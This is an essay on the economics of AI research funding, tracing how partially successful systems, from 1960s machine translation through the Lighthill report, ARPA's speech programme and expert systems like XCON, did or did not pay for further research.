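# How commercial payoff from partial success affects the pace of AI research

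## How an unfinished technology can pay for its own research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do work for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text or diagnosing an illness. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for most of that time their systems have fallen well short of their goals. A partial success is a system that does some of what its makers intended, or does it unreliably. Many partial successes are useless outside the laboratory, but others have a commercial payoff, meaning revenue or cost savings for whoever sells or uses them. A translation program that garbles one sentence in ten is unsuitable for a contract, but it may be good enough for a shopkeeper who wants the gist of a foreign supplier's email.

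For decades the dominant paradigm, or broad approach to building AI, was to write down rules and facts by hand. Today it is machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data. Historians agree that an AI winter, a lasting fall in funding for AI and interest in it, began in the late 1980s. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the supposed earlier winter of the 1970s never reached most of the field. He does think that early AI was unusually exposed to the whims of government agencies, because a handful of laboratories did most of the work and they needed very expensive computers. Perhaps most important, in his view, the field went decades without a technology of clear commercial potential that might have attracted other sponsors.

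Machine learning earns money while it is still incomplete, which plausibly makes its backers less likely to cut off research. Whether earnings protect research depends on how they grow as the system improves and on how much the next improvement costs. Early earnings alone are not enough, because expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules hand-written from the knowledge of human specialists, also earned money while incomplete, and their market still collapsed.

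### Money, information and tools

A company sells an imperfect system and spends some of the revenue on a better one. Investors will also fund research if they expect revenue later, and a flawed product with a growing number of customers is one of the better reasons to expect it. Money from customers is safer, because people who find a product useful will keep paying for it even if they have never heard of the company's long-term goal, whereas an investor who stops believing in that goal may stop paying at once.

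AI companies in 2026 rely on both kinds. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had $14 billion in run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year). That figure had grown tenfold in each of the past three years, but the company was still not profitable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was confident that extremely capable models were only a year or two away, but less sure how many more years would pass before the largest revenues arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an interviewer that even a slight miscalculation in spending could ruin the company. Strong sales also don't guarantee that investors' expectations are realistic. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference session, held in the middle of an AI boom, at which Drew McDermott of Yale described a deep unease among experienced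 researchers that expectations were too high and would end in disaster.

The economic model *GATE* (2025) uses equations to describe how unfinished AI can fund its own development. Investment buys computing power, which the model counts in units adjusted for better methods. Computing power automates tasks, which raises the output of the whole economy, and part of that output goes back into AI. Since the loop runs through the whole economy, no particular AI company has to make a profit for it to work. But tasks must become automatable a few at a time. If they all became automatable on the same day, there would be no extra output to reinvest beforehand.

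Besides earning money, an unfinished technology can give researchers information. If a test shows the error rate falling from 20% to 18%, they learn that a change worked, without needing customers and long before the system is good enough for its intended purpose. Customers add evidence about which errors matter and which tasks people want done. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, describe start-ups that release a "minimal viable product", such as a website with 10% of the planned functions, to check their assumptions before spending heavily on the rest. If customers like a program's summaries of their email, that shows there is a market for summaries, but it is very little evidence about whether the same paradigm can do a scientist's job.

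The third channel, tools, needs no outside customer. An unfinished AI can help researchers finish it, for example by writing code or running experiments. In a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, until at some point AI doubled the speed of AI research as a whole (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He thought the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky asked whether journal editors had to speed up as well, and Christiano replied that he meant overall output, with whatever bottlenecks remained in practice. Overall output is the right measure, and it is much harder to increase than the speed of any one task. If coding takes up a quarter of a project and an assistant halves the coding time, the project finishes only an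 eighth sooner.

### Paying for one step at a time

Few backers commit all the money for a long project at the start. Under staged funding, a backer pays for one step and decides on the next after seeing results. Kerr and colleagues show why this matters with an example. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It is worth $100 on average, so nobody should pay for it. Suppose a preliminary test has a one-in-ten chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project is worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after subtracting the $110 cost. A one-in-ten chance of $890 is worth $89, so the test is worth running at any price below that. The project's overall odds are still 1%, but the test lets the backer stop after a bad result and save the $110.

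Backers value that right because they are poor at telling good projects from bad ones in advance. Kerr and colleagues studied American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, and the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total gross return. At one successful venture capital firm, partners' initial scores for companies had a correlation of 0.1 with the eventual return. A partial success is therefore worth more to backers than what it earns, because it lets them test a project before paying for the rest and may recover some of the test's cost.

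Funding a project in stages makes it easier to start but also easier to stop. Even when the results are good, the next round of money may not appear, because markets have turned or investors have moved on to another sector. Investors call this financing risk. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in a separate paper, argue that it does the most damage to innovative ventures, for which the option to continue or stop is worth most. They suggest that extremely novel technologies may need "hot" financial markets to get through their early years. A venture can protect itself by raising more money at the start, but its backers then give up part of their right to walk away, which makes the project less attractive to them. Sales can reduce the risk without this drawback, because a company whose revenue covers even part of its research has to ask investors for money less often, or for less of it.

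### An invented example

How much sales protect a project depends on how the payoff changes as the project advances. Suppose a project needs ten steps, one a year, and each costs $100 million.

With a graded payoff, each improvement in a system earns more money. Suppose every finished step adds $100 million a year in sales. Backers pay for the first step, sales from that step pay for the second, and from the third year on there is money left over. Even if all the backers lost interest after the first year, the work would continue, provided the owners chose to keep paying for it.

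With a threshold payoff, a system earns almost nothing until it is nearly complete or nearly faultless. Driverless cars are the usual example, since a car that still needs an alert driver doesn't save the driver's wages. If nothing in the invented project sells until the tenth step is finished, backers must supply the full $1 billion, and after the first step they must agree nine more times to continue. If they renew with 90% probability each year, and each decision is independent, the chance of nine renewals in a row is 0.9 to the ninth power, or 39%. At 80% a year it is 13%. Most of these projects would lose their funding without anyone having shown that they couldn't work, although the technology is just as feasible as before.

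In practice, investors' refusals are correlated because investors move into and out of sectors together. A bad year for one AI project is therefore likely to be a bad year for the others. Several threshold projects could lose their backers at the same time, which would look like an AI winter from the outside.

Threshold projects can sometimes raise money before they are finished by selling intermediate results, as Kerr and colleagues found in biotechnology. A new drug earns nothing until it is approved. But if a start-up's research raises the estimated chance that a candidate drug will become a blockbuster from 0.1% to 5%, the start-up can sell that result to a pharmaceutical company. The buyer can check the science, and patents protect the seller. Clean-energy start-ups also need large sums and long horizons, but the market for their intermediate results is much less developed, and venture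 capitalists largely stopped funding new ways of producing renewable energy after a brief burst of enthusiasm for solar power and biofuels. In AI, a large company that expects to use the finished system itself could buy intermediate results as pharmaceutical companies do.

Suppose the graded project also has an upkeep cost, the cost of keeping a deployed system correct as its scope and surroundings change. Let this be $10 million a year times the square of the number of steps finished. We use the square because whoever adds a new part must check it against all the old ones. After *n* steps, yearly net income in millions of dollars is 100*n* − 10*n*². Expert systems are the closest historical case.

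| Steps finished | Yearly sales ($ million) | Yearly upkeep ($ million) | Net income ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 7 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 9 | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Backers have to add $10 million in the second year, because income from the first step no longer quite covers the next. After that the project supports itself comfortably for a while. Net income peaks at $250 million after five steps, and after nine it has fallen to $90 million, which again does not cover another step. The owners could pay for the tenth from their savings, but the finished system would earn nothing. They already have a reason to stop after the fifth, because the sixth costs $100 million and lowers yearly income by $10 million. So a partial success can be very profitable and still give its owners no commercial reason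 to improve it. The problem would not show up in sales figures, since sales double between the fifth step and the tenth.

So far every step has cost the same, which is unrealistic for a technology whose builders keep buying more computing power. Suppose costs triple every year while revenue doubles. The share of costs that revenue covers then falls by a third each year. A project that starts with $100 million of each has $3.2 billion in revenue and $24.3 billion in costs after five years, so it needs $21.1 billion a year from outside. If investors withdrew at that point and revenue held steady, the company could still pay for its current step, but the work would take between seven and eight years instead of one, while a threshold project in the same position would stop altogether.

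A loss of this kind is not always a bad sign. If each step earns one and a half times its cost in the following year, and costs three times as much as the step before, then every step makes money. But each year's revenue covers only half of the company's spending, because the company is already paying for the next step. Once costs stop rising, the company is profitable within a year. Amodei and the interviewer John Collison discussed AI models in these terms, treating each as a standalone profit-and-loss account, in Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products* (2025). An outsider who sees only the yearly loss can't tell such a company from one whose revenue is falling further behind its costs.

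### Does a slightly worse version come first?

The graded case assumes that early steps are worth something to somebody. The best-known argument for expecting this of AI comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Christiano was writing about how abruptly very advanced AI would change the world, and he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first, and if the technology is extremely valuable, the slightly worse version is already very valuable.

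Christiano also made the point in terms of investment. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone else to raise half as much, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collect the profits in the meantime. On this view, competition among investors leads them to fund the intermediate systems. Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains broadly like ours but no real industry. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas people who build AI will try to make it useful at every stage.

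Yudkowsky rejected most of the essay in a 2021 response. He agreed that a technology nearly always has some precursor, but denied that the precursor has to be useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their powered Flyer, but these were not just versions of the Flyer that flew at a fifth of the speed. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but he judged that only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. He could think of no earlier company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value. Yudkowsky thinks such threshold payoffs are common.

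He also doubted that the slightly worse version would attract the money. An exciting result may persuade a board to put $100 million into scaling up when the system just before it had persuaded nobody. Even a useful system may earn little. Regulation can keep it off the market. By his account, designing a new vaccine takes a day, and the rest of the time is spent getting permission to sell it. Competitors may also offer much the same product, in which case most of the benefit goes to their customers. This matters for research funding because research budgets come out of what sellers earn, which can be much less than what buyers gain.

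Christiano's reply was mostly about the size of the field. He would expect a sudden leap, like the one DeepMind made with its Go-playing program AlphaGo, when a large laboratory takes over a problem that had mostly occupied individual programmers. He thought leaps should get rarer as spending rises, because someone will already have tried the easy improvements. He expected investment to reach the trillions eventually. When Yudkowsky asked whether current profits or hopes of future profits would pay for that, Christiano said largely hopes, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions as well.

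Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a testable disagreement over Codex, OpenAI's program for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that its value would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Doubling from $10 million in 2021 gives $320 million in 2026, whereas Fortune reported $14 billion for Anthropic alone. The comparison is rough because Codex was one product and Anthropic sells much besides programming help, but Christiano's guess still looks much too low as a guide to the industry's earnings. Events have supported his view that weak systems could earn money. They are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's view, which allowed for almost any path. Christiano was not certain of his own view either, and gave an abrupt transition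 about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the exchange on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The claim that unfinished AI can pay for its own research is weaker than the one Christiano was defending. It doesn't require weak systems to transform the world economy, only to earn or promise enough to pay for the next step. Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to a major technology if they can find a niche without too much regulation. But he also thought the decisive advance might well come from an odd prototype, whereas revenue and investment collect around products that already sell. In that case, commercial payoff would protect the paradigm that was already selling and leave its eventual replacement as dependent on patient backers as AI was in the 1960s. One of his examples was AlphaGo. Other companies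 were investing billions in better software at the time, but no other team of about 15 people with comparable corporate hardware was trying to build a system like it.

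## Government money and few products, 1956 to 1980

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. A research programme needed a richer sponsor, which in the 1950s usually meant the military. The military accounted for about 80% of federal research and development money in that decade, according to Thomas Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote their theorem-proving program while working at RAND, a non-profit that served the US Air Force, and the Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network.

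In the 1960s the main funder of AI research was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. Researchers did not have to compete formally for grants or commit to delivering anything specific. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT. He gave MIT a great deal of money, went back there to run the project he had funded, and then returned to ARPA for a second term. Those ties would look much too close today, although the same office also supported early work on computer graphics and the Internet.

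ARPA didn't expect its laboratories to sell anything, and they had little to sell. Many of their programs dealt only with chess positions, puzzles or toy blocks on a table. In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Haigh links such predictions to the lack of products, because researchers with so little to sell had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. This was risky, because sponsors judged the next application by the promise that had won the last grant.

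### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first area to suffer. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for research on it for about a decade, mainly to read Russian technical papers. In 1964 an advisory committee, ALPAC, began to review the work for them. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), considered two reasons for a government to pay for research. The research might be intellectually important and relevant to an agency's mission, or it might soon save money or meet a practical need. The committee concluded that the agencies had mostly paid for the second reason, and it judged the results by that standard.

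The results were poor. One system translated the Russian word *luk* as "onion/bow", and another called guinea pigs "maritime piglets". In a test on physics papers, people who read raw machine output had 29% lower comprehension and read 21% more slowly than people who read a human translation. Human editing narrowed the comprehension gap to 13% but added to the cost. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service charged only $16 per 1,000 English words. It had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

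Machine translation at the time cost more than the cheapest human translators. Its quality could improve by degrees, but it would earn little until it could compete with them. The size of the market was a lesser problem, although ALPAC was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily on mechanising such a small trade. Americans spent about $22 million a year on translation, including private business, so a machine that halved the bill would have saved $11 million a year. The research had cost about $20 million over ten years by ALPAC's count, though Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a history of the report, thinks the true figure was nearer $12–13 million.

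More modest uses of computers did help. In an experiment at a West German military translation agency, translators without a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text took 66% longer on average than those with one. ALPAC's figures also implied that raw machine output was cheaper than human translation for documents with few readers. By Hutchins's account, the committee assumed that people took twice as long to read machine output, and calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the US government's need for Russian translation and ignoring commerce and industry. ALPAC did observe that companies had themselves paid for computerised hyphenation of newspaper text, perhaps because that market was easy to measure. This fits Haigh's argument well, since private money went into language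 processing where there was an obvious product.

The report ended substantial US government funding for machine translation for about twenty years, but some of the decline came earlier. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Georgetown's project, whose system ALPAC explicitly criticised, had received no funding after 1963. A project at the University of Texas lasted until 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from Siemens, the German engineering company. The Air Force still had documents to read and continued to translate them by machine. ALPAC also wanted the scientific research to continue. Its chairman recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which was more than the agencies had been spending on translation research.

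### The Lighthill report in Britain

Britain's two main AI centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted money for expensive American computers. The Science Research Council was worried by these requests, so it asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Agar (2020) reports in *What is science for?* that Lighthill worked on it for 39 days and charged £491.40.

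The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which the council published with replies from other scientists, sorted AI into three kinds of work. One was advanced automation, which aimed to produce useful machines, and another was computer modeling of the brain and mind, which aimed at scientific understanding. The third was a "bridge" between them, mostly robots and programs that imitated human abilities in very simple settings. Lighthill thought that AI made sense as a single field only if the bridge work was worthwhile, and he found that work the most disappointing of the three. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, replied that most AI researchers would lose intellectual contact with Lighthill as soon as they took this classification seriously.

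Lighthill's main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows so fast that a method that works on a toy problem can be hopeless on a real one. Programs did better when researchers gave them a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject, as in DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. But he argued that much of the intelligence in such programs came from people.

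Lighthill also compared advanced automation with ordinary engineering. The regulator had accepted that an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with classical control methods, had a failure rate below one in ten million. A British company had considerable commercial success with conventional programs that analysed microscope images. An unfinished AI system therefore had to compete with simpler machines as well as with people. Lighthill credited the field with useful programming languages, but these gave the council little reason to pay for robots. Donald Michie at Edinburgh had helped to launch a company that sold software for POP-2, his department's own language, and Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew about it.

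In *Brain boxes*, Royal Society archivist Bushell (2025) writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. It is less clear how much the report itself caused this. Haigh says that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar claims only that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and traces Lighthill's criticisms to a lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Researchers at Edinburgh had also quarrelled over administrative duties and access to computers, and the university had considered moving one group into a separate department. That group's leader, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill, while Michie defended the work and asked for more money for computers. Product sales might have helped Michie survive a hostile report, though they wouldn't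 have settled the quarrels.

### A speech project that met its targets

ARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme ran from 1971 to 1976. A study group led by Newell proposed numerical targets for it, avoiding the vague promises that had caused so much trouble elsewhere. The targets were for a system that would understand connected speech, in which words run together as they do in conversation. Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, achieved the best result. Reddy compared it with the original specification in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

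| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | many | five, men and women |
| Sentences misunderstood | under 10% | 5% |
| Computation per second of speech | about 300 million instructions | roughly a tenth of that |

Before processing any speech, Harpy combined every sentence its grammar allowed, with the possible pronunciations, into one large network. It then recognised a sentence by finding the path that best matched the sound. At each step it dropped all but the most promising paths, a technique called beam search, which kept the number of paths manageable. Reddy called the project one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

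ARPA did not renew the programme. According to KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*, the agency resumed speech funding only in the mid-1980s. One likely reason is that the programme's targets were suited to a good experiment rather than a useful product. Harpy handled only document requests phrased in a restricted grammar, and each sentence cost about $5 to process. It also needed a speech sample from each user in advance. In a separate test on spoken digits, its error rate was 2% with the sample and 7% without it. Over the telephone, where a business might well have wanted such a system, the rate rose to 11%.

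The programme's other systems were further from being useful. Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, misunderstood 16% of sentences that used the same simple grammar. HWIM, built by the contractor BBN to answer questions about travel budgets, understood about half of its test sentences.

ARPA also had a new director, George Heilmeier, a physicist who took over in late 1974. Licklider later recalled that Heilmeier had seemed "dead against AI" at first, and wished he had explained the subject to him more patiently. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, which quotes this recollection, adds that ARPA cut its basic research budget under Heilmeier as the speech project ended. In an interview, Heilmeier (2007) remembered that the Pentagon wanted results that could affect national security. This doesn't prove why the speech money stopped, but it suggests that passing the test was not enough,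 because a director could accept Harpy's numbers and still see no military use for the system. IBM was developing statistical speech recognition at its own expense in the same years, so it did not need his approval.

### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Many popular accounts group these decisions together as a "first AI winter", usually dated from 1974 to 1980. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* describes a sequence in which breakthroughs failed to arrive, machine translation lost its funding, and then Congress limited ARPA to research with direct military value. But Haigh attributes the limit on ARPA to fears during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research, so it was not a response to AI's lack of progress.

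Haigh dates the law to 1973, while Popular Science dates it to 1969. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* also describes a law of November 1969, the Mansfield Amendment, that demanded closer military relevance from defence research. If the restriction began in 1969, it can't have ruled out ambitious AI projects on its own, because ARPA launched its speech programme two years later. It did make some kinds of AI harder to justify. In August 1975 an ARPA official wrote to McCarthy about a new funding proposal, in a message preserved by SAILDART (1975), an archive of the Stanford laboratory's computer files. The official warned that the request was far above the available budget, and that headquarters would not spend so much on formal reasoning because mathematical proofs had little bearing on defence problems. The objection about relevance would presumably have applied to pure mathematics too.

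Haigh's evidence against the winter comes mainly from the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the increase can't just reflect the growth of computing. Mentions of artificial intelligence in a large collection of English books also rose through the decade.

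These figures are good evidence that interest in AI didn't collapse, but much weaker evidence about funding. SIGART's bulletin later described American AI as a few highly visible sites with major projects, many smaller groups, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. ARPA's largest contracts went to the first group. Thousands of new members could have joined from the other two groups while MIT and Stanford were losing funding, and Haigh accepts that any slowdown at ARPA hit the elite laboratories hardest. A count of American members is also weak evidence about Britain, where there is stronger evidence that funding fell.

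Membership is an even weaker guide to the pace of research. A new member might only be reading the newsletter, and an active researcher might be waiting for time on a suitable computer. Yearly budgets, the number of funded researchers and their access to machines would be better measures. Haigh presents his figures only as a first step, and they justify the fairly narrow conclusion that American AI as a whole did not have a winter, in the sense of a lasting fall in both funding and interest. Machine translation did have something like one, as did basic AI research in Britain.

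The growth in membership also qualifies Haigh's point that AI depended on a few sponsors. By the late 1970s AI had spread to many more universities. Professors there could teach the subject and publish papers without an ARPA contract, although a project as large as Harpy still needed a sponsor.

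## Expert systems: real savings and a collapsed market, 1980 to 1993

Expert systems gave AI a product that private companies wanted, and for a few years the field depended much less on a handful of government laboratories. Some companies saved millions of dollars a year by using them, but most of the specialist suppliers did badly. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a slump in AI that lasted two decades. Expert systems are therefore the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks that earnings from partial success will keep a paradigm alive.

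### How a program reasons with rules

An expert system has a store of rules and an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to the facts of a case. Here is an invented and much simplified set of rules for assembling a computer:

- If the order includes a disk drive but no controller that can run it, add a controller.
- If a controller has no free slot to plug into, add a backplane, the board that holds the slots.
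- If a backplane doesn't fit in any cabinet on the order, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer wants to add a disk drive to a machine whose slots and cabinets are all full. At first only the first rule applies. Once the program has added a controller, the second rule applies, and then the third, so the order grows from one part to four. The engine repeatedly compares the rules with the facts, picks a rule whose conditions hold and carries it out. It stops when no rule applies. Other expert systems work backwards, from a possible conclusion such as a diagnosis to the facts that would support it.

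Specialists can rarely state all the rules they follow. A "knowledge engineer" therefore interviewed them, drafted rules, ran the program on test cases and traced each wrong answer to the rule responsible. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known promoter of the approach, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. His group also showed that the engine could be reused. They removed the medical rules from Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, and called what was left Emycin. Engineers could then load such an empty program, or shell, with rules about another subject.

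### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let buyers of its VAX computers choose from about 400 components. A typical order contained 90 of them, and about a fifth of orders lacked something necessary. Employees called technical editors checked every order and planned how to assemble it. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs.

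In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem. His program was known as R1 at the university and XCON at DEC. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalls that a prototype with about 250 rules took three months to build and could handle simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. DEC then gave it 50 real orders, and six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The company began using XCON regularly in January 1980.

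DEC's savings were the industry's best advertisement. According to Haigh, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, while Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million for XCON alone. Both figures presumably come from DEC, which also sold computers to AI laboratories and had reason to overstate the savings. But XCON replaced slow and expensive work, and DEC kept paying for it throughout the decade.

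Time adds that for several years XCON was the only commercial expert system by which other companies could judge the technology. It was an unusually favourable example. McDermott and DEC had nearly started with an older line of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. McDermott thought that if they had done so, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

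### What it cost to keep XCON correct

XCON did worse in daily use than in its formal test. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott divided the causes fairly evenly among five categories, two of which were wrong input data and misunderstandings by the person reporting. This suggests that roughly one order in four had a real fault in the rules or the parts database. DEC had expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right by then.

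The reports showed the developers what the factories needed. One factory manager complained that XCON always added missing parts to incomplete orders. This shocked McDermott, since DEC had wanted the program largely for that purpose. But factories built what they could from the original order while someone asked the customer about the missing parts. The developers changed XCON to produce plans for both the original order and the completed one, which took about 50 more rules.

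Sources disagree about the size of the first release because they count different things. McDermott's *R1* (1980) reports 772 rules, 480 of them specifically about configuring computers, and Haigh gives only the second number. A 1980 rewrite merged many rules and cut the total to about 500, but the program soon grew again. Polit's *R1 and Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, gives a total of 2,500 rules by the middle of the decade. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200.

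| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 (prototype) | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
| Mid-1980 (after the rewrite) | about 500 |
| December 1980 | about 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year because DEC kept releasing new products. A new disk drive, for example, could require new rules and make old ones wrong. XCON still performed well enough, but Soloway and colleagues found that it was getting harder to change. DEC was rewriting it again, this time in a new language called RIME, to make it easier to maintain.

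Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. The group responsible for it had 12 people at the end of 1980. By 1989, according to Haigh, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

DEC could afford this. Even if each of the 59 cost $150,000 a year, a high estimate for 1989, the total was just under $9 million, less than a quarter of the reported savings. Upkeep also seems to have grown less steeply than in the invented example, where it rose with the square of the system's size. Between 1980 and the late 1980s, the number of rules grew about sevenfold and the staff about fivefold, and the larger staff also looked after other systems.

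XCON's savings depended on how many orders DEC received, but its upkeep depended on how many products DEC sold and how often they changed. A smaller manufacturer with the same range of products and a tenth of the orders would have saved $4 million a year and still had to spend nearly $9 million on upkeep. XCON was therefore weak evidence that expert systems would pay at most companies, even though it clearly paid at DEC.

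### How long other systems lasted

Estimates of how many expert systems were in use vary widely. *Where are the ‘real’ expert systems?* (1989), a British literature survey, found few reports of systems in actual use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* later found published records of 440, nearly all in papers from 1986 onwards. Companies had little reason to publish details of a system that gave them an advantage, and those that did publish were probably prouder of their systems than most. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former industry analyst recalls a United Airlines speaker saying in 1984 that an in-house system for pricing flights was gaining the company over $100 million a year. The analyst assumed at the time that the speaker had misspoken.

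The best evidence on how many expert systems survived comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill started with a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, traced an important subset of the systems by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them. It is hard to know how bad that is without a similar survey of ordinary business software. But because the catalogue listed commercial systems, the sample presumably left out many prototypes that never reached users.

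Gill also attributed the short lives of many systems to managerial problems rather than to poor technical performance or a failure to meet economic goals. These problems included users who did not accept the system, developers who left, difficulty in moving from development to maintenance, and changes in company priorities. At least two of these are closely tied to maintenance. An ordinary program can run for years after its author leaves, but if half of an expert system's rules need changing every year, it will soon give wrong answers once the company loses the people who understand them. A system that met its economic goals in 1987 could therefore still be too much trouble to keep.

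Smaller systems were easier to maintain. *Expert systems in UK business* reports that a typical British project took between three months and two years of one person's time to build. Upkeep was a serious responsibility, but much lighter than for large programs in COBOL, the standard business language of the time. The survey also notes that a large expert system was more than a scaled-up small one. A company could therefore easily earn money from a modest set of rules and still have no way to turn it into something like XCON. The first few steps had a graded payoff, in the sense used earlier, but further progress was harder to pay for.

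### Empty shells and Lisp machines

Most of the savings from expert systems went to the companies that used them. Their suppliers had to earn money from shells, consulting or hardware. The leading software suppliers were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, argues that shells were never a viable business for them. The expensive part of building an expert system was turning specialists' knowledge into rules, and a shell included none of that knowledge. Customers wanted a program that already contained some knowledge of their industry. Teknowledge's standard demonstration chose a wine to go with a meal, using about 40 rules according to Software Memories, so a bank or an airline could learn very little from it about how much work its own system would need.

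Suppliers could do that work for their customers, and many became consultancies. But consulting revenue grows only as fast as a firm can hire consultants, and few people had the skills. Suppliers could also sell the same shell many times, but a rule about VAX cabinets was useless to an insurance company, so they had to write the rules, which customers valued most, nearly from scratch.

Lisp machines failed for a different reason. Lisp was the main programming language of AI, and it ran slowly on most computers of the time. Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated, both spun out of MIT, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp and excellent programming tools, and Texas Instruments made a competing line. But companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and Senator writes that the specialised machines could not keep up. Designing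 a processor costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand or a million of them. In 1989, Sun said only about 5% of its revenue came from AI, so its other customers were paying for most of its improvements.

That last figure comes from Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an industry newsletter that estimated each supplier's sales from interviews and partial records. It describes its method as "less than scientific", but its estimates are among the few that break down sales by type of product.

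| US sales of expert system tools ($ million) | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools for PCs and workstations | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Tools for mainframe computers | 11 | 22 |
| Tools written in Lisp | 20 | 22.5 |
| Tools for one kind of problem | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 67.5 | 80.5 |

Several suppliers went out of business in 1987 and 1988, but total sales rose by about a fifth in 1989. The growth was mostly in mainframe tools, which let many employees use an expert system alongside the company's existing software. Customers were becoming more confident. The newsletter announced that "the AI winter is over" and predicted even better years in 1991 and 1992. Its forecast for the industry was wrong, but the sales estimates suggest that demand survived the first supplier failures.

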